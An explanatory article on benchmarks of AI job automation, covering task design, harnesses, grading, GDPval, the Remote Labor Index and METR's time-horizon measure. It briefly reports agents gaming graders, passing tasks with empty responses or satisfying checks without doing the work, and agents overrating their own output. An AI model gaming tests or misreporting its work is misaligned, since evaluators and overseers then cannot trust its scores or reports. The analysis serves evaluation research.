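# Benchmarks of AI job automation: measuring dangerous capability without giving developers an easy target

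## What automation benchmarks are and why safety researchers build them

An automation benchmark is a fixed set of work tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure how much human work an AI system can do unaided. The tasks resemble those people do at their jobs, such as fixing a fault in a program, filling in a tax form, or asking colleagues for figures. These benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a web browser. It works on a task over many steps instead of giving a single reply.

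AI companies run tests like these to improve their products, while safety researchers use them to warn of danger. An agent that can complete a long office task may also be able to carry out a fraud, and one that can do an AI engineer's job could help build its own successor. According to *METR Updates & Research Directions* (Barnes, 2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wanted a measure that rises as models become more dangerous, in steps even enough for people to see how many remain before an agreed threshold. Barnes hoped that AI company staff, the US government and the EU would use the results.

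Developers can also use the same score as a target, and much of the debate about automation benchmarks is about what happens when they do.

### One task, from instructions to score

Suppose a test-maker wants to know whether an agent can handle routine accounts work. She invents a small firm and writes an instruction for its newest employee: collect the sales team's March travel receipts from the shared folder, ask the people concerned for any that are missing, mark hotel nights that cost more than the travel policy allows, and post the finished spreadsheet in the finance channel of the company chat. The task consists of this instruction and a statement of what counts as success.

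The environment is everything the agent can look at or change while it works. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software firm, with working websites for code, shared documents, project tracking and chat, and a second language model playing the agent's colleagues. The accounts task needs a similar environment. In it, a colleague named Dana still has a hotel receipt that belongs in the folder, and she will send it if the agent asks.

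An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model picks an action, such as opening a folder. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action, returns the result, keeps a record and enforces time limits. Then the model picks again. (Engineers also use "harness" for the program that runs a whole set of tests and adds up the grades, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the evaluation harness.) A score reflects both the model and its harness. When Xu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in two different harnesses, it finished 8.6% of their tasks in one and 4.0% in the other. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and too little of it leads them to underestimate what the model can do. Barnes reported very large gains from a small amount of tailoring, and admitted that testers cannot be sure they have found the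 best set-up.

When the agent stops, the test-maker grades mainly the result, not the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader can be a program, another language model with written criteria, or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent but can reject good work that takes an unexpected form. People are slow and expensive, but testers still use their judgments to check the other two.

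In this case the agent finds the folder, never writes to Dana, and guesses her hotel bill.

| Checkpoint | How the test-maker checks it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Opens every receipt in the folder | Program reads the activity log | 2 of 2 |
| Gets the missing receipt from Dana | Program searches the chat | 0 of 2 |
| Totals match the answer key | Program compares cells | 2 of 4 |
| Marks the hotel nights over the limit | Program compares cells | 1 of 1 |
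| Posts the sheet with a clear note | Language model reads the note | 1 of 1 |

That makes 6 points out of 10. Xu and colleagues turn points into a score with a simple formula:

score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, so the accounts agent gets 30%. In a worked example from TheAgentCompany, an agent that earns 4 points out of 8 on a project-management task gets 25%. The formula strongly favours finished work, since 9 points out of 10 would give a score of 45% and the tenth point would raise it to 100%.

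An agent's behavior varies between runs, so testers run each task several times. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The second figure is probably more relevant to a firm that wants its expenses right every month.

The 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do the same work. So the test-maker hires a few accounts clerks, gives them the same instruction and folder, and finds that they take about fifty minutes and nearly always remember to message Dana. This result is called a human baseline, the time or quality that skilled people achieve on the same tasks. Baselines are expensive to collect, and Xu and colleagues, who had already spent about 3,000 hours on their 175 tasks, lacked the resources for one. Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR did collect one for RE-Bench, their test of AI research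 engineering. It has only seven tasks, but they gathered 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts.

The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30% of the tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles (2026) found that the best agent's score on another office benchmark rose from 43% of tasks in March 2024 to 89% in June 2026. A benchmark with scores that high is nearing saturation, the point at which it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI builds benchmarks itself, and the host of its 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed* estimates that most new ones last a few months before saturating, and very good ones a year or two.

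### The 2023 request for proposals

Several automation benchmarks exist because one funder asked for them. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) announced on 10 November that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, would fund tests of how close agents could get to doing consequential real-world work. At the time, some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors.

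Open Philanthropy argued that existing tests could not settle the matter, because most consisted of self-contained exam questions and the few that tested agents used games or simple web look-ups. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about future scores on exam-style benchmarks but still disagreed about the risks.

The call asked for benchmarks from which people could extrapolate whether and when agents would be able to do three things:

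- Replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market. Under Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University benchmark for web based tasks*, a grant of $547,452, Graham Neubig led work on a test of what software engineers, managers and accountants do on the web. Neubig is also a co-author of TheAgentCompany.
- Cause destruction on a large scale if they tried to, for instance by stealing billions of dollars, killing thousands of people or spreading biological weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM cyberoffense benchmark*, a grant of $2,937,000, paid for a test of agents' cybersecurity skills.
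- Greatly speed up research and development, AI research above all, by automating steps that had held it back. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* lists a grant of $863,143 for a test of this ability.

By July 2024 the programme had paid out $25 million and closed. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later used benchmarks from the programme, including Cybench (cybersecurity) and LAB-Bench (biology), to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a second, narrower call for harder tasks directly linked to a specific catastrophe, and it wanted benchmark developers to keep some of the tasks private.

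The 2023 call ranked proposals by three priorities, labelled the three Cs. The first is construct validity, or how closely a score tracks what its makers want to measure. The idea comes from psychology. For example, asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is a doubtful measure of well-being, since some will exaggerate to make a good impression. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

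*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a valid benchmark of AI agents. Success at the task has to require the ability being tested, and a passing grade has to mean that the agent succeeded. In a bookkeeping task, for example, an agent could succeed without any accounting skill if the shared folder already held a finished March spreadsheet that it could copy. If the grading program looked only for a file with the right name, an empty spreadsheet would pass.

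Open Philanthropy also wanted to measure the effect that agents would soon have on the world, and an accounts task with flawless grading could still be a poor guide to that. It therefore favoured tasks from real professions and held games to a higher standard, since nobody knows what a given level of skill at chess implies about the economy. Even tasks set in an office can differ from real work. Xu and colleagues started from a US government database of occupations but wrote most of their tasks from their own knowledge of such workplaces, and they caution against concluding from the scores that any particular job is at risk. Later benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index start from professionals' paid work instead.

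The call's next criterion was that a benchmark's hardest tasks should be consequential, meaning that success would plainly matter. Its example was a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had proposed, in which an AI system is told to make a million dollars. The working threshold was lower. A benchmark needed at least one task that would take an expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. A fifty-minute task involving travel receipts would not meet this threshold, though a task of that length could be among the benchmark's easier ones.

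The remaining priority was a continuous scale. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50%, and a test whose scores rise that abruptly gives little warning. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to prevent this, but it suggested giving partial credit and including tasks that range from easy to very hard. For example, a test of whether an agent can trick a particular person into giving up a password might also score the smaller tasks involved, such as researching the target, writing the email, and copying a university's login page.

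In exchange the funder was willing to give up four things that benchmark builders normally prize:

- **Low cost.** A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run.
- **Objective scoring.** People could grade the work by judgement.
- **Exact reproducibility.** The same agent could get different results on different runs, for instance because the task involved dealing with real people.
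- **Many tasks.** Ten or twenty would do, where WebArena, a well-known test of web browsing, has 812.

Benchmark builders did not always take up the call's offer. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks, runs on anyone's own machines and relies mostly on programs for grading. Xu and colleagues concede that their tasks are on the simple side because a program has to be able to grade them. RE-Bench, with its seven tasks and long human attempts, is much closer to what the call described.

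Open Philanthropy offered this trade because it expected realism to be expensive, and it did not state hindering developers as an aim. But an engineer trying out a hundred changes to an agent in a week would also want cheap runs, automatic grades, repeatable results and plenty of tasks.

### Three different worries about optimisation

Critics who call a benchmark easy to optimise against may have any of three complaints in mind.

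A benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks on an airline customer-service test, because some requests were impossible to fulfil and the grader counted empty responses as correct refusals. A developer is gaming a benchmark when it raises the score by means that do not improve the ability being measured.

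A score can also lose its forecasting value, meaning its usefulness for predicting what AI will do outside the test, even when nobody cheats. The standard example, which comes up in Epoch AI's podcast, is a model that answers PhD-level science questions very well but cannot do all of a PhD scientist's work.

The last complaint is that a benchmark can make a real ability arrive sooner. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (Cotra, 2023), which also asked safety researchers whether the programme would do harm, named two ways this could happen. Better measurement could reveal commercial uses and draw in investment, or it could let researchers improve their designs faster. The second may have happened with coding. Xu and colleagues suspect that models handle programming better than paperwork partly because of famous coding benchmarks, and partly because there is so much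 public code to train on. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who built a task for METR, makes the investment argument against METR's best-known chart, which plots the length of task that AI can complete.

The remedies for these problems can conflict. A stricter grader would have caught the silent airline agent, but it would not narrow the gap between exam questions and laboratory work. Closing that gap requires more realistic tasks, and a developer who trains an agent to do well on a faithful copy of real work ends up with an agent that can do the work. Keeping the tasks secret makes gaming harder and prevents developers from training on them, though investors can still read the published score.

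## Economic value: what tests on samples of paid work show about jobs

Unlike TheAgentCompany, several newer benchmarks are built from work that professionals get paid for, and scores on some have risen quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, the best agent matched or beat the human professional on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026.

The meaning of the 41% figure depends on how the testers picked the projects, what they gave the agent, how they marked the results and how separate tasks add up to a job. It is not the share of remote jobs that AI can do.

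### Where the tasks come from

To build GDPval, OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. Brand and Burnham (2026) describe two of the tasks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote that has to meet World Health Organization standards. In the other, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Experts took about seven hours per task on average. Each occupation has the same number of tasks however many people work in it, so the overall score is an average across occupations, not across workers.

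Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that people had already finished. The team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought old projects from them for an average of $41 each. They discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected this way and added some work by other people, with permission. The final set has 240 projects, 230 of them private. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, but a few very large projects raise those averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

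Most of the projects produce something to look at or listen to. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features, which took 60 hours. The projects lean towards design and media because evaluators view the results in a web browser, so the team left out work that a browser cannot easily display, such as back-end programming. It also left out physical work, work that takes a long time to show results, tutoring (which needs a client) and project management (which needs a team). The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories.

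APEX-Agents was made by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI. The benchmark's 480 tasks cover only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and each takes an expert about two hours. In one, the agent decides whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. Professionals wrote the tasks, but Mercor also used language models to make them harder. That should delay saturation, but it weakens the case for treating the tasks as a sample of real work. If banking analysts spend much of their week on easier work, a low score understates how much of the week an agent could handle.

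Agents' Last Exam is much broader, with over 1,000 multistep professional tasks in 55 fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they think this kind of breadth is a mistake. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that AI affects the economy very unevenly and that many tasks are not worth the price of the strongest models. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and instead covers areas such as chip design, biology and AI that improves itself.

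This is a sensible way to follow the newest models, but the resulting scores are a poor guide to how the typical worker will fare. Researchers who compared agent benchmarks with real employment in 2026 found that the benchmarks already covered it poorly. Brand and Burnham also criticise the benchmarks' names, because the Remote Labor Index covers only a small part of remote labour and GDPval only a small part of GDP.

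JobBench tests agents on tasks that workers want to delegate, which makes it useful to anyone building a product that people will welcome. It does not fully measure how replaceable a worker is, because an agent could do every chore that an accountant dislikes and still be unable to do the part of the job that clients pay for.

### What the agent has to work with

For each GDPval task, the agent gets written instructions and often some reference files. It can search the web and run code, and it hands in documents, usually in Microsoft Office formats. On the Remote Labor Index, it gets the client's brief, the client's files, and a note listing the file formats that evaluators can open. APEX-Agents puts the agent in a simulated office without web access. For the data breach question, the folders hold the facts of the case and articles on the relevant law, but also papers about another client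 and privacy laws from outside Europe. There are also duplicate files and half-finished projects, and the agent has to work out which files matter.

In all three tests, the agent reads one set of instructions, works alone, and hands in one set of results. It cannot ask what the client meant or show anybody a draft. A person making five earbud animations would probably send the client the first one before starting the others.

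The lack of feedback makes the work harder in one way, but the work is also easier because someone has already found out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues got each brief from the freelancer who had completed the project, and asked them for clarifications or missing material when necessary. An agent therefore starts with a brief that a competent person has shown to be sufficient, whereas real clients leave things out.

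The inputs are also tidier than most workers are used to. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide the relevant material and little else. Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelancers, who usually start a project with little background, but not for employees, who have to handle many files, programs and tasks at once. They prefer the clutter in APEX-Agents but admit that they cannot tell how realistic it is.

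Adding clutter to a task cannot recreate the company around it, with its policies, processes and strategy. An agent could perfectly apply the written travel policy that the accounts clerk from the previous section would have. But after a year in the job, she would also know that the finance director lets the Tokyo team exceed the hotel limit during trade fairs. Benchmark builders also remove confidential and personal data, which may simplify the material further.

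Some GDPval tasks may get easier every year even if models don't improve. Over half the tasks depend on research, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still in the future. A model tested after that period can look up what happened.

### Who marks the work

In GDPval, experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, then choose the better one or call it a tie. The best result in Brand and Burnham's review is from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. People usually quote the combined figure, 74%. Another version of GPT-5.2 got 71% with only 50% wins, so the two look closer on the combined figure than on wins alone. Brand and Burnham still prefer the combined figure, because some tasks leave little room to improve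 on the human's work.

By this measure, GPT-5.2 Pro beat the professionals more than twice as often as it lost to them. But a loss can be minor or serious. For example, the AI's price quote might have been laid out slightly less well than the expert's, or it might have had the wrong prices.

The Remote Labor Index uses a more commercial standard. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found them inadequate for work such as design, which can satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

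The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every submission failed. Two evaluators who rejected everything without looking would agree 100% of the time. The team expects agreement to fall as the AI's work improves and the decisions get harder.

Human grading is slow. APEX-Agents instead uses a language model to check each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because about 90% of the answers are text and the facts are fairly objective.

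AI grading works much less well for the freelance projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update on the index, describes an AI judge that the team tuned to match human evaluators' verdicts on four earlier agents. The judge then passed 17.9% of the work by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people had passed only 6.3%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8%, compared with 8.3% for people.

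One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and an attractive picture that came from an image generator rather than the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI judges are bad at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it can be used to find out which agent is better, but not how often a client would pay for the work.

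### From 2.5% to 41%

| Date | Best agent on the Remote Labor Index | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 2.5% in the first row is six projects out of 240. They were small projects, for which freelancers had charged a total of $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 that the whole set cost. Across all the agents in that first round, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the submissions, missing pieces in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

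The last row comes from Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.2, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled about every three months, and warns against projecting that trend to 2030. The trend could not continue for even six months, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

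Scores on APEX-Agents have risen almost as much. The top score was 30% in February 2026. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, plus or minus about five points. Mercor has released version 1.1 of the benchmark, so some of the difference may come from changes to the test.

Current performance on GDPval is harder to determine because OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a substitute called GDPval-AA, in which a language model compares different AIs' work on the public tasks. The comparison leaves out the human experts' work, so it can rank models but cannot show how often they match a professional.

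Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Opus 5.5 remains ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA. Yet Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, though both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. The difference may come from the type of work, since GDPval consists mostly of research and writing and the index mostly of long media projects, or from unusual preferences in the AI judge's grading. A firm choosing a model would want to know which test is more like its own work.

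OpenAI's published comparison of models on Agents' Last Exam includes cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, although Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. These gaps do not show how much of the exam remains unsolved. The cost difference may matter more to employers, because a twentyfold saving can change which tasks are worth giving to an AI.

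### How much of the rise comes from the harness

The early scores on the Remote Labor Index were probably too low. At first, agents had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and the agents' computers had little of the software they needed. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents using the Linux desktop had to use free alternatives. Another setup let agents type commands and call on other AI models to make pictures, voices and video. The quality of their videos was limited by the video generator, which was bad at rendering text.

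Brand and Burnham suspect under-elicitation on APEX-Agents as well. Its harness gives the model 79 special tools to manage while it works. Many of these just repackage well-known programming tools that the model could probably use better directly. For GDPval, testers ran Claude models through the Claude website, as many users do, but the models might have scored higher in a coding agent.

By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety had a much stronger set-up for its index. Each model ran in a coding agent that professional developers use, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, where the work needed it, a powerful graphics chip. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the team also added a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until it passed the inspection or the budget ran out.

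Some of the jump from 4.2% to 15.8% must be due to these changes to the set-up, but better models seem to have mattered more. The team had already extended the time limit and installed more software before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. In the mid-2026 tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had the same kind of set-up as Fable 5 and scored far lower, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. Testing a 2025 model with the 2026 set-up would show more clearly how much the set-up contributed.

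A weak harness lowers a model's score, while clear briefs and tidy folders raise it above what the model would achieve in real work. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Underestimates are more worrying for safety researchers because they make a capability look further away than it is.

### Ten tasks at 90%

Suppose someone fixed all of these problems, and a well-equipped agent passed 90% of a fair sample of an accounts clerk's tasks. It would be natural to think that the agent could nearly do the clerk's job. But suppose the monthly accounts require ten tasks, all of which have to be right, and that success on one has no bearing on success on the others. The chance of getting through the month is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

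0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So the agent completes the accounts in about one month out of three. To complete them in nine months out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each task.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks are independent. An agent that averages 90% could complete the accounts anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. The rate is 0% if it always passes nine of the tasks and always fails the tenth, and 90% if it fails all ten in the same months and passes all ten in every other month.

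The early results from the Remote Labor Index look more like the first of these cases. Agents did well at editing sound, generating images, writing reports and coding simple charts. They did badly at architecture and video games, where they often could not check what they had made. An agent that cannot check its work on one part of a job will keep failing at that part, even if its average score is high.

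Putting GDPval's 74% into the formula gives a 5% chance of completing ten tasks. That calculation is wrong because it counts a report slightly worse than an expert's as a failure, even though such a report may be usable.

A job also includes work that none of these tests cover, such as noticing that something needs doing and deciding what can wait. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. They expect a change closer to the one in programming, where people do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. More recent evidence is consistent with this view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

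### Jobs built around the agent

The calculation with ten tasks can also make people worry too little, because it assumes that nobody steps in when the agent makes a mistake. If a clerk catches every error and the agent gets one more try, with the same 90% chance of success, its success rate on each task rises to 99%. It then completes all ten about 90% of the time.

Testing agents on samples of paid work also assumes that the job will stay the same. The agent in the previous section failed its accounts task largely because it never asked Dana for her hotel receipt. Instead of waiting for a better agent, her employer could give the sales team company cards that send every receipt straight to the shared folder, so nobody would need to ask for it. A benchmark that copies the old procedure would still penalize the agent for missing a step that the firm no longer uses.

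An agent can eliminate whole jobs even if it cannot do any of them from start to finish. For example, a department of ten clerks who each work 40 hours a week does 400 hours of work. If an agent takes over tasks that filled 280 of those hours, and people spend 40 hours checking its work, 160 hours of work remain for people, enough for four clerks. If checking took 200 hours, the department would need eight.

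A lot depends on how long it takes to check an AI's work. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index needed only 11 minutes per project on average, compared with the 29 hours professionals took to do the work. But the evaluators had a professional's finished version for comparison, and an empty file is quick to reject. A real client has no finished version, and competent work with one serious mistake takes longer to judge.

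These costs are easy to leave out of estimates of what AI will save. Mazeika and colleagues calculate a figure they call autoflation, the fall in the total cost of the projects if each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it acceptably:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

Failed attempts and the time spent checking results reduce the savings from using an agent. If a freelancer would charge $200 for each of two projects, and an agent does one well for $50 but fails at the other, the freelancer still has to do the second. Counting only the agent's successful attempt and the freelancer's fee, the total falls from $400 to $250, a saving of 37.5%. But if the failed attempt also cost $50, and checking both results took $40 worth of time, the total is $340 and the saving is 15%.

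Cheaper work can also lead people to buy more of it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that clients were combining skills in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that result, and AI-related projects could grow while other work declines. Still, most of the index's projects came from Upwork, where the mix of work is already changing.

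Mazeika and colleagues doubt that new kinds of work will protect people from automation as they have in the past. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs too. Tests on a fixed set of old projects cannot settle whether this is right, because the set does not include those new jobs.

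## Task length: measuring capability by how long the work takes a person

A score on the Remote Labor Index cannot exceed 100%, and it isn't directly comparable with a score on GDPval because the two benchmarks use different tasks. METR reports its results in hours instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

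METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The chart has become famous. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thought many people had first encountered the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark.

A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours, and when it succeeds it is typically several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People often misread the four hours as the time the model spends working.

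### Timing the people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the ordinary average is five hours and the geometric mean is four. If nobody has tried or finished a task, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take.

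These professionals start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the project might finish much sooner, just as a clerk who handles the travel receipts every month would probably take less than the fifty minutes that newcomers needed.

Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade the result. Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have understood before.

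The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look into suspicious passes, because agents sometimes find ways to satisfy the grading program without doing the work. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

### From passes and failures to a number of hours

METR fits a curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale every doubling takes up the same distance, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from ten hours to twenty. The formula for the curve is:

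p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one exercise do not dominate the result.

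For a hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, a one-hour task gives log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2, and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.30), or about 77%. On a 16-hour task, the difference between the logarithms is −2, and the same calculation gives about 23%.

Employers will usually want better odds than 50%. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

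t = h ÷ 2^(ln 4 ÷ β) = 4 hours ÷ 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes

The same model's 99% horizon would be 71 seconds, if the curve were reliable that far out. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explained why in a January 2026 METR post on the method's limitations. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task lengths, almost all of them free of mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass 99% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

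A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length often succeeds consistently at some tasks and fails consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. For 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. The previous section's calculation, in which a second try rescued nine out of ten failed tasks, was therefore optimistic, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

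Long tasks are probably harder because they offer more chances to go wrong. When METR published the paper, it suggested that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple version of this idea, in which an agent has the same small chance ε of failing at each of a task's n steps. Its chance of completing them all is (1 − ε)ⁿ. An agent that fails at 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.5% has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even though the success rate on each step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. A horizon can therefore grow exponentially while an ordinary accuracy score rises slowly towards 100%.

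### From minutes in 2023 to a work week in 2026

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
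| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and include METR's March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* converts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR's January 2026 update enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the update lowered the estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

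Part of this apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions, from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, while the horizons of two older GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

By May 2026 the enlarged set had few tasks left that the best models could not do, and METR began to warn that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but that they still did worse than people on METR's new tests of judgement. The horizon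 now doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold each year.

A work week is a rough figure. METR mostly estimated how long the new tasks take people instead of measuring it, so the current horizon may be less certain than a statistical interval would suggest.

### How far off the hours could be

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from the real tasks and attempts, some of them more than once, refits the curve to that sample, and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Kwa takes these intervals seriously and had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

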